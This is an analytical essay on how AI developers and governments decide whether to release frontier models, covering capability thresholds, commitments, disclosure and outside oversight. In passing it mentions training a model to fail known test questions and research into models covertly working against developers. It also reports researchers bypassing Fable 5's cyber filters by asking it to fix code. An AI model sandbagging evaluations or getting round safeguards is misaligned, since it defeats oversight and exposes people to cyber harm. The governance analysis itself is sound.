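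According to Karnofsky, one of the main attractions of declaring thresholds in advance is that people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year expects the commitment to require safeguards next year, while someone who thinks the ability will never come has agreed to little more than some testing. He hopes thresholds will also help with open weights, by shifting the debate from whether open models are good or bad to which abilities should rule out publication.

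Declaring a threshold early also gives a company time to prepare. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of finishing the safeguards for its third safety level before it had a model that needed them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic applied safeguards of that level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The hiring fits the argument, though Anthropic might have hired the same people without a written threshold.

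The Frontier Model Forum argues that regulators and the businesses that deploy models also need advance warning, because protecting against biological and cyber risks can take a lot of money and time. It objects to "ad hoc" decisions partly because they make it hard to weigh benefits against risks. Without a threshold set in advance, managers have to decide both how much danger is too much and whether the model poses that much, possibly in one meeting in the week before launch.

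### Why good intentions in January fail in June

All this assumes that the company keeps its promise. The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why even a decision-maker with excellent motives might break a promise.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The government could say that it will never pay for levees there. But once houses are standing, protecting them is the best thing to do. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government makes the sensible choice at each point and still ends up with houses in the wrong place and a large bill.

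A simplified version of their algebra shows where the loss comes from. Let *x* be what people do first, *p* the policy that the government chooses afterwards, and *S*(*x*, *p*) how well things turn out. By the time the government chooses, *x* is settled, so it picks the *p* at which

∂*S*/∂*p* = 0.

But people chose *x* by guessing *p*. A government that could fix *p* beforehand would take this into account and pick the *p* at which

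∂*S*/∂*p* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*p*) = 0.

The extra term is the effect that expecting a policy has on what people do. A government that decides afresh each time leaves it out, because the houses have already been built. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences when the two won the economics prize, explains that the result requires neither a conflict between the government and its citizens nor unforeseen shocks. Kydland and Prescott would take discretion away from policymakers, but not because they think policymakers are "stupid or evil".

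Something similar can happen with Plover, the invented model that is good at breaking into computers. In January the company plans to train it and sell it from June. A misuse filter would take the product team all spring to build. The team would rather spend the spring on features, and it gets a bonus if Plover launches in June. The directors are conscientious and count harm to strangers as if the company had to pay for it. In millions of dollars:

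| | Sales | Harm | Filter | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the filter in spring, release in June | 100 | −5 | −10 | −60 | 25 |
| No filter, release in June | 100 | −60 | 0 | −60 | −20 |
| No filter by June, hold until December and build it | 40 | −5 | −10 | −60 | −35 |
| Never train Plover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The directors announce in January that they won't release the model without a filter. If the team believes them, it builds the filter, because it can't launch in June otherwise, and the company comes out 25 ahead.

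But the team can work out what the directors will do in June. By then the 60 for training is gone whatever they decide. Without a filter, releasing Plover is worth 100 − 60 = 40, and holding it until December is worth 40 − 5 − 10 = 25. They will release it. So the team builds features, the directors shake their heads and release Plover, and the company is 20 worse off than if it had never trained the model. In January they would have ruled this out. Nobody has since changed their mind about the harm or learned anything new about Plover. (If the directors foresee all this in January, they don't train Plover, and they lose the 25.)

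Writing the rule down isn't enough to solve the problem. In June, releasing is worth 15 more than holding, so the directors keep their word only if breaking it would cost the company more than 15 in lost customers, resignations or fines. Breaking a private resolution costs almost nothing, and breaking a published promise costs more but perhaps not enough. If sales were ten times as large and everything else stayed the same, releasing would be worth 940 and holding 385. Breaking the promise would then have to cost more than 555, or 37 times as much, to keep Plover off the market.

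Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker broke them, and that were slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to the research they started. By this standard, a company that can rewrite its framework shortly before a launch has hardly bound itself, and several developers have already weakened their promises.

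The rule can still respond to circumstances. Kydland and Prescott noted that a policy can depend on whatever people can observe, and an if-then commitment has this form. It fixes in January which test results and safeguards the decision to sell Plover will depend on, but not the decision itself.

### What publication adds

The directors could put a strict rule in the internal manual and hope that their own staff would hold them to it. To see what they would lose by not publishing it, it helps to borrow a list from legal philosophy. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller described eight ways to fail to make law. *Declaring Law*, an article on his debate with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, sets out the eight matching requirements. A capability threshold could fail every one of them:

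| Requirement | How a threshold could fail it |
|---|---|
| General | It names Plover and applies to no other model |
| Public | It exists only in an internal manual |
| Prospective | The company writes it in June, after seeing Plover's test results |
| Clear | It forbids "substantial" help to attackers without saying how much that is |
| Free of contradiction | Its passages disagree about who approves a release, as in Meta's framework |
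| Stable | It changes with every launch |
| Possible to follow | It demands proof that nobody will ever get past the filter |
| Matched by official action | Plover crosses the line and goes on sale without the safeguards |

Publicity is only one of the eight requirements. The company with the internal manual could meet the other seven, but outsiders couldn't tell. A dated public document at least shows that the rule came before the test results, and it lets people compare the company's conduct with the rule.

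Hart replied that Fuller's principles were about efficiency, not morality. Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, argues that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer and wavered on whether the principles had moral significance. Whoever was right, Hart's objection applies to AI thresholds, since a threshold can satisfy all eight principles and still be too high to protect anybody. Fuller was also writing about law, whereas an AI company writes its own rule and usually decides whether it has complied.

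Publishing thresholds in advance lets outsiders predict release decisions, compare similar cases and detect breaches. Each of these requires a different amount of information.

To predict a decision, outsiders need to know the rule and have some idea of what the model will be able to do. If a company says in January that it expects its next model to cross the cyber threshold, power companies can budget for repairs in the spring. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that, before training begins, developers state a model's expected capability, whether it will approach a threshold, and the expected dates, computing power and data. Because capability tends to rise with computing power and data, a government could notice if a company forecast a modest model from an enormous training run.

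Comparing similar cases, such as Plover and its sister model Dunlin, requires test results as well. Belfield would also compare companies, so that one company's vague forecasts look worse beside another's precise ones.

To catch a breach, outsiders must know what the company did, including which safeguards were working on launch day. Belfield suggests checking the company's conduct against its earlier statements twice, during testing after the model is trained and again at release. A developer that publishes little besides its thresholds therefore mostly helps people predict what it will do. Meta's promised preparedness reports would also help them check what the company did, if the redactions are light.

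The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Under the commitments, companies should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A government may catch a breach this way, but the public has to rely on the government's account.

### What experts want from thresholds

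*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in August 2025, reports a survey from autumn 2024. It asked experts what thresholds should look like and what should happen when a model exceeds one. The researchers invited 379 people: 268 from the AI expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Of the 379, 166 took part and 116 finished. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

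| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| When a model exceeds a capability threshold, the company should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| It should tell its board | 1.20 |
| It should tell an independent public body | 1.16 |
| If it cannot provide adequate safeguards, it should pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
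| When a model exceeds any threshold, the company should make it public | 0.81 |
| Because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Schuett and colleagues report that experts widely agreed that companies should disclose when a model exceeds a threshold, but did not agree on what else companies should do. The experts supported telling the board or a public body more strongly than telling everyone. Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of telling a public body than the other respondents were (0.5 against 1.33).

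The experts look a little less divided in the numbers than in the summary about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. They supported extra safeguards quite strongly. They also supported something close to Karnofsky's full commitment, a pause when adequate safeguards are impossible, about as much as they supported making thresholds public. Support fell to 0.50 for the looser statement that capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause development, and opinions varied more on this statement than on almost any other.

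The 0.00 applies to a statement about risk thresholds, which depend on estimates that nobody trusts much, and the statement's wording included that reason. The statement didn't directly cover strict rules based on capability, so the 0.00 is not a rejection of strict rules in general.

The survey can't show that thresholds are a good idea, because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask experts whether they were. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. The survey does show that experts who had accepted this premise wanted outsiders to be able to check the results, and that very few wanted companies to set the thresholds by themselves.

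### Vague lines and convenient ones

Supporters of thresholds acknowledge considerable weaknesses in the existing ones. Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of California, Berkeley, call thresholds one of the few barriers to the release of truly dangerous models. But they also find the methods and reasoning in company frameworks ambiguous and see no real external accountability.

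A vague threshold constrains very little. Suppose a framework forbids "substantial" help to attackers, and Plover raises a novice's chance of a successful break-in from 2% to 4%. One director could say that the chance has doubled, while another points out that 96% of novices still fail. Both could have signed the framework in good faith, and neither would obviously be breaking it, so the rule fails Kydland and Prescott's test of simplicity. Karnofsky's tripwire is also inexact, because his 10% is only an example and he leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum still lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open problem, and the tests can be wrong.

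A precise threshold can also be useless if the company sets it higher than it expects its models to reach. If the directors expect Plover to break into two of ten test servers, they can set the threshold at eight and then truthfully report that no model has crossed it. One participant in a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey warned that a computing-power threshold set too high would be "a decorative measure", and the same can be true of a capability threshold. Still, if the company publishes the figure of eight, people can object to it before Plover exists, which they couldn't do if it were only in an internal manual.

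In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues welcomed the report and Google's work on safeguards, but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds.

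Karnofsky also expects that voluntary promises will not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Early commitments can even include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a developer without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. METR's suggested wording would require a company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. This makes the commitment harder to abandon, as the Plover example requires, but the company still judges for itself whether the rival is dangerous enough to justify doing so. In the longer term, Karnofsky favours regulation stricter than developers would choose for themselves.

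## The case for judging each release on its own facts

A company with a vague or badly placed threshold can write a better one, or it can decide that thresholds aren't worth writing and judge each model once it exists. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) works out when, for laws in general, judging case by case costs less than writing rules in advance.

In his terms, a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides after the drive what was excessive. Rules usually take more work to write, since somebody has to study the question in advance for every road and driver, but less work to apply, since courts don't have to study it again and drivers don't have to guess the answer. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when similar cases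 come up often.

### Ten decisions to break even

For Plover, the rule might be the threshold of breaking into a test server. The standard might be "release the model if its benefits justify its risks". Suppose the rule takes 100 days of staff time to write and 1 day to apply, while the standard takes 10 days to write and 10 to apply. After *n* decisions the rule has cost 100 + *n* days and the standard 10 + 10*n*. The two are equal when

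100 + *n* = 10 + 10*n*, so *n* = 10.

| Comparable decisions | Rule (days) | Standard (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 40 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 40 | 140 | 410 |

Ten comparable decisions are harder to reach than the number of releases suggests. The nine Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis studied released 857 models in under six years, or about 95 each, but a small model that answers shopping questions has little in common with one that can attack a bank. A developer has a model whose release is seriously in doubt perhaps three or four times a year.

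Even those few can differ a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners in April, calls the release decision novel in several ways. For instance, the jump in ability was larger than for most earlier models. Anthropic was also worried enough to hold its first 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely.

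Thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. Many of the changes were small, but Anthropic has reworded two of its four thresholds since February, one of them twice. If each rewrite takes 50 days and the company makes three comparable decisions before the next rewrite, using a threshold takes 53 days in total, while deciding case by case takes 30.

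These figures favour discretion for one company counting only its own time. Kaplow also counts the burden on people who have to work out beforehand how the law will treat them. If forty banks and power companies each try to forecast the Plover decision, 41 organisations apply the test to a single release, which takes 141 days under the rule and 420 under the standard. Most of those days are other people's, though, and the company may not care about them. A rule also looks better when companies share it. Twelve companies with three decisions each would apply the test 36 times, which takes 136 days under a common rule and 370 under a common standard. So a regulator or an industry body has a much better reason to write thresholds than a company acting alone.

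### Lines that catch too much and too little

A rule is over-inclusive if it catches cases that don't pose the danger, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Plover's threshold can be both. It would block a model that breaks into three test servers but needs $200,000 of computing time for each, even though hardly any criminal would use it at that price. It would also allow the release of a model that can't break into any of the servers but can phone a power company's help desk and persuade the staff to reveal their passwords.

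Even a precise threshold can be a poor measure of danger. In its 2025 framework, xAI said its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted chemistry and biology questions in a test. The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had not tied this limit to any particular threat scenario. The limit also ignores which questions the model answers, so a model that answers 1 in 25 passes even if it answers the most dangerous one in the set, while a model that answers 1 in 10 fails even if its answers are useless to anyone with a laboratory.

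Mythos Preview shows that a list of thresholds can omit a dangerous capability. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and Anthropic withheld it from general availability largely for that reason. The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, and Anthropic stated that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. The directors used their own judgement to recognise a risk that was not on the list. However, OpenAI and Google both had cyber thresholds, so a better list would also have covered this risk.

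The same model shows how a threshold can cover too much. The threshold for novel weapons applied to any model that could "significantly help" certain well-equipped teams to make them. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive in general. It had meant something more like constant access to a world-leading expert, which Mythos Preview did not provide. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold to cover models that can stand in for scarce human specialists.

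The new wording is better, but a supporter of fixed commitments will notice that Anthropic tested the model, found that the original wording didn't fit if read literally, and only then explained what it meant. The Plover directors could do the same in June with worse motives, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

Kydland and Prescott allowed a rule to depend on anything people can observe, so the company could try to fix both faults with a more detailed rule. Kaplow likewise separates how simple or complex a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A careful judgement does better than a crude threshold partly because the threshold lacks detail, which is a separate matter from its being set in advance.

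Detailed rules take a lot of work to write, though. Suppose the decision on Plover should depend on five facts: its success rate, the strength of the filter, who the customers are, which flaws are still open, and what rivals have released. If each can take three values, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the company will encounter about three of them before it next rewrites the rules. Many combinations lead to the same decision, which reduces the work, but that doesn't help if the decision also depends on a sixth fact that nobody thought of in January.

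In June the directors may also see an option that the rule didn't list. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, to give defence priority. A threshold whose only listed responses were "add safeguards" and "hold back" wouldn't have included this option.

Mistakes can be added to the earlier sums, in which the rule and the standard each cost 110 over ten decisions. Suppose the rule gets two models wrong at a cost of 30 each, which brings its total to 170. Directors who judge case by case get those two right but give in to launch pressure once in the ten decisions, at a cost of 60, so their total is also 170. The choice depends on whether a rule's bad fit does more damage than directors giving in to pressure, and nobody has real figures for either.

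### Anthropic's reasons for weighing overall risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 set something close to a yes-or-no test. Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it was above one and the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, the company has still had to address its thresholds, but it has given more weight to an assessment of total risk. Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post on the new version.

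The main reason for discretion is that capability thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

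When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. It also credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons requests. So the thresholds were fairly effective inside the company despite the ambiguity, but less effective at persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince governments and rivals to act, but it is hard to persuade them when the company isn't sure whether it has crossed one.

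Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". These are reasons to promise less, and they help explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but they don't show that an overall judgement measures danger better than a threshold does. Anthropic could have kept yes-or-no thresholds and attached easier safeguards to them, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

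One real advantage of an overall assessment is that some unanswerable questions stop mattering. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It put filters and access controls on the model regardless, and argued that with these in place the risk was very low but not negligible. Under a strict yes-or-no test, people could have spent weeks arguing over whether the model had passed the threshold and still ended up with the same filters.

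Anthropic acknowledges, though, that its conclusion involved judgement calls. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many objective tests that they were no longer very informative, so the remaining evidence was noisy trends and the impressions of staff who had used the model. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide whose arguments are adequate.

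In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the new reports for their transparency but noted that they still rest largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It was also concerned that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. That concern seems fair, because a less careful company could easily claim that it too had looked at everything and found the risk acceptable.

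### Discretion in the open

Nothing in the argument so far requires secrecy. The directors can weigh every fact about Plover in June and then publish what they weighed.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, made the general case for this in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He wrote about officials such as police officers, prosecutors and parole boards, who make important decisions about people's lives with little supervision. Davis thought they needed some discretion, because no set of rules could do justice to every case, but he wanted to cut back unnecessary discretion and control the rest. He argued that officials should publish their criteria, findings and reasons, treat earlier decisions as precedents, and let others review their decisions. He criticized the United States Parole Board for keeping people in prison without telling them why.

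At Plover's company, Davis's method might go like this:

- In January the directors publish the facts they will consider, such as uplift, safeguards, customers and unrepaired flaws, without saying how much of anything is too much.
- In June they publish what they found about Plover and why they chose limited release.
- In autumn, when the sister model Dunlin is ready, they either treat it like Plover or explain the difference.

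The third step guards against arbitrariness. Precedent also makes discretion cheaper. Suppose the standard still takes 10 days to write, but each new kind of case now takes 15, because the directors have to write out their reasons, and each repeat of a familiar case takes 2. Ten decisions with three new kinds among them cost

10 + (3 × 15) + (7 × 2) = 69 days,

against 110 for either the rule or the unstructured standard. If no further new kinds turn up, the rule doesn't draw level until the 51st decision.

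Precedent doesn't help with the first case of its kind, however, so in January the power companies still can't predict what will happen to Plover. A clever director can also write plausible reasons for either decision, so published reasons restrain the directors less than a published threshold would, at least until there are several precedents to check their reasons against.

### What a company can reasonably keep back

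Some grounds for keeping findings and reasons confidential are good, the clearest being that certain details would help an attacker. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would call for stronger protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Meta published its threat scenarios in 2025 but withheld the breakdown of how someone could carry each one out.

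This justifies withholding details that an attacker could use, but it seldom justifies withholding the decision or the reasons for it. Plover's company can announce that the model broke into two of ten servers through unreported flaws, and wait to name the flaws until the software's makers have repaired them. A list of dangerous capabilities is harder to publish in part, because the entries may tell an attacker what to look for. Showing the list to a few competent bodies is a sensible compromise, provided that at least one of them is free to say publicly that it is inadequate. The Frontier Model Forum isn't an obvious candidate for that role, because it is an industry body.

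Tests can also lose their value once people know the questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions and Plover can answer 30% of them. Someone posts 50 of the questions online with the answers, and Plover memorises them in training. It now scores 65, from the 50 it memorised and 15 of the other 50, and the testers may raise a false alarm. A company that wanted a low score could instead train its model to fail the questions it knew were coming. Anthropic's listed reasons for redacting a risk report are legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The list doesn't include keeping test questions secret, but it isn't meant to be complete.

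Examination boards publish the syllabus and past papers but keep the next paper secret. An AI company can similarly publish what a test measures, the pass mark and some sample questions, then release the whole test when it retires it. Beforehand, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of the test, a short code computed from the file. A reviewer who later receives the file can recompute the code to check whether anyone has swapped in an easier test.

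Trade secrets deserve more suspicion, because the company profits from keeping them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the risk of Mythos Preview acting harmfully on its own, omits some text because it would aid misuse and some because it is commercially sensitive. One of the commercial cuts is in a passage about whether the good behaviour of earlier models is evidence about the new one. A note marks the cut, but readers can't tell how much is missing from this important part of the argument. A company needs to protect its training methods from competitors, but it can usually say what a method achieved without describing the method.

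National security differs from the other grounds because the company may have no choice. A government can forbid it to publish a finding or even show the finding to an ordinary reviewer. The company can still disclose that a gap exists, and the government can appoint a reviewer with the necessary clearance. If neither happens, the public has to trust the company and the government, the two parties that made the decision.

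Where the public can't have the details, the best substitute is an independent reviewer who sees them and reports publicly. Anthropic has written down fairly exacting terms for this:

- Reviewers see the whole risk report, divided among several of them if necessary, apart from what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
- They may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary management, has to approve them.
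- Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of the hidden text matters to their disagreements with the report.
- They may not reveal confidential information, but may otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct.

At least 200 of the company's employees also see the unredacted report. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic committed to showing the redacted text to some external reviewers and asking them whether the redactions were appropriate. Davis would probably have approved of most of this, although reviewers who comment on a finished report see less than evaluators working inside the company could.

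The weak point is when Anthropic has to use these reviewers. The trust can request a review at any time. Otherwise, a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. So although the policy gives more weight to overall judgement, it still depends on a yes-or-no threshold to decide when outside review is compulsory, and Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed it. In April it judged that Mythos Preview had not, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

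## The case for outside control of the release decision

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek each judge their own models against their own thresholds. Supporters of outside control object to this even when the company is careful, because they think a company with revenue at stake should neither set the limit nor judge whether a model exceeds it.

### Why the seller makes a poor judge

The directors in the Plover example counted harm to strangers as if the company had to pay for it. Real companies pay for only some of it. Suppose that Plover would do $90 million of harm without its filter, and that lawsuits would make the company pay a tenth of any harm. By June the training money is gone, so the remaining sums, in millions of dollars, are:

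| | Counting everyone | Counting only the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a filter | 100 − 90 = 10 | 100 − 9 = 91 |
| Hold until December and build the filter | 40 − 5 − 10 = 25 | 40 − 0.5 − 10 = 29.5 |

Holding Plover back is better by 15 when the effects on everyone are counted, but releasing it is better for the company by 61.5. The company's interest in release can also affect where the threshold is set and how an ambiguous test is interpreted.

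Honest mistakes are a problem too. Suppose six companies each build an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A single outside judge who is equally accurate would have a 10% chance of wrongly allowing a release. But if the models are safe and the judge wrongly finds them dangerous, none of the six companies can release theirs.

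Moving the decision outside the company doesn't remove every temptation. In the original example, releasing Plover in June was the better choice even with all the harm counted, so a conscientious regulator would have given in just as the directors did. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example was itself about a government. An outside controller may therefore need a rule fixed in advance as much as the company does.

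### Laws that enforce the company's own promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If such a developer changes its framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

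California thus lets the company set its own threshold. A $1 million fine is much less than the $61.5 million that Plover's company gains by breaking its promise. The directors may not even need to break it, since they can amend the framework in June, explain why, and release the model. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is harder to sue over a promise of "adequate safeguards" than over a promise that a filter will withstand two weeks of attacks.

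New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress may override some of these state rules. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator a stronger basis for oversight. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A signatory still defines its own risk tiers, but it must report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally with evidence from independent evaluators.

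Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or recall a model. If Plover's company had a turnover of $4 billion, the maximum fine would be $120 million, and the directors would expect to lose by releasing if they thought the chance of paying it was above 51%. The company must also reduce risk whatever its framework promises, so a vague framework protects it less than it does in California.

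### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Under a mandatory audit, as in Illinois Senate Bill 315, an outsider checks the developer's compliance, and the developer can't refuse. An auditor at Plover's company could establish that Plover had broken into two servers and that nobody had finished the filter. But unless the law also gave the auditor standards for the threshold, a company that had set its threshold at eight servers would pass the audit.

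Developers have also volunteered to let outsiders in. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

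OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November and said, as ITPro reported, that they supported its commitments under the accord. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, set out the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to test whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
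- METR sets its own priorities, but within one training run. It had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents.
- Transluce has six weeks for its work and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The two plan a further eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

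Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat. They may bear a grudge, but they had been close to an earlier outside investigation and knew what an evaluator would need to ask for.

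The terms protect critical findings reasonably well once an evaluator has them. They protect the choice of what to evaluate less well, since OpenAI has to agree to the scope beforehand and a question outside it may never get an answer.

### A threshold set by the government

The American executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the threshold to someone else. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells federal agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to:

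- ask whether a model they are building qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners

The order says that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also gives nobody rights to enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the agency has misjudged its model can't sue under it. Officials may share assessments with developers, but the benchmark is secret. This makes it a hidden rule, like the internal manual at Plover's company, but kept by a government agency.

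| Approach | Who writes the line | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer, then the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer, then the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within duties set by the Act | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible restriction or recall |
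| Mandatory audit, as in Illinois SB 315 | The developer, unless the law sets standards | An outside auditor | A bad report, plus any penalty the law attaches |
| Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord | The developer | Outsiders, within an agreed scope | Bad publicity |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The director of the National Security Agency | Federal agencies | Nothing under the order itself |

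Within the same month, the government restricted two companies' models in ways the order didn't provide for.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong filters against cyberattacks. Mythos 5, with fewer filters, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Government testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had approved the release.

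The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the filters. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

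Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had received only a verbal account of a narrow bypass, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases.

The two sides disagreed about what the bypass could do. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable found several flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them, and that every other model Anthropic tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a great deal of revenue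 at stake, and the government hasn't published evidence for the other account.

Lutnick's letter gave yet another reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. It also notes that the letter covered nearly all foreigners, although the rule it cited is about users from a defined set of countries.

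The legal basis was doubtful too. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable customer receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

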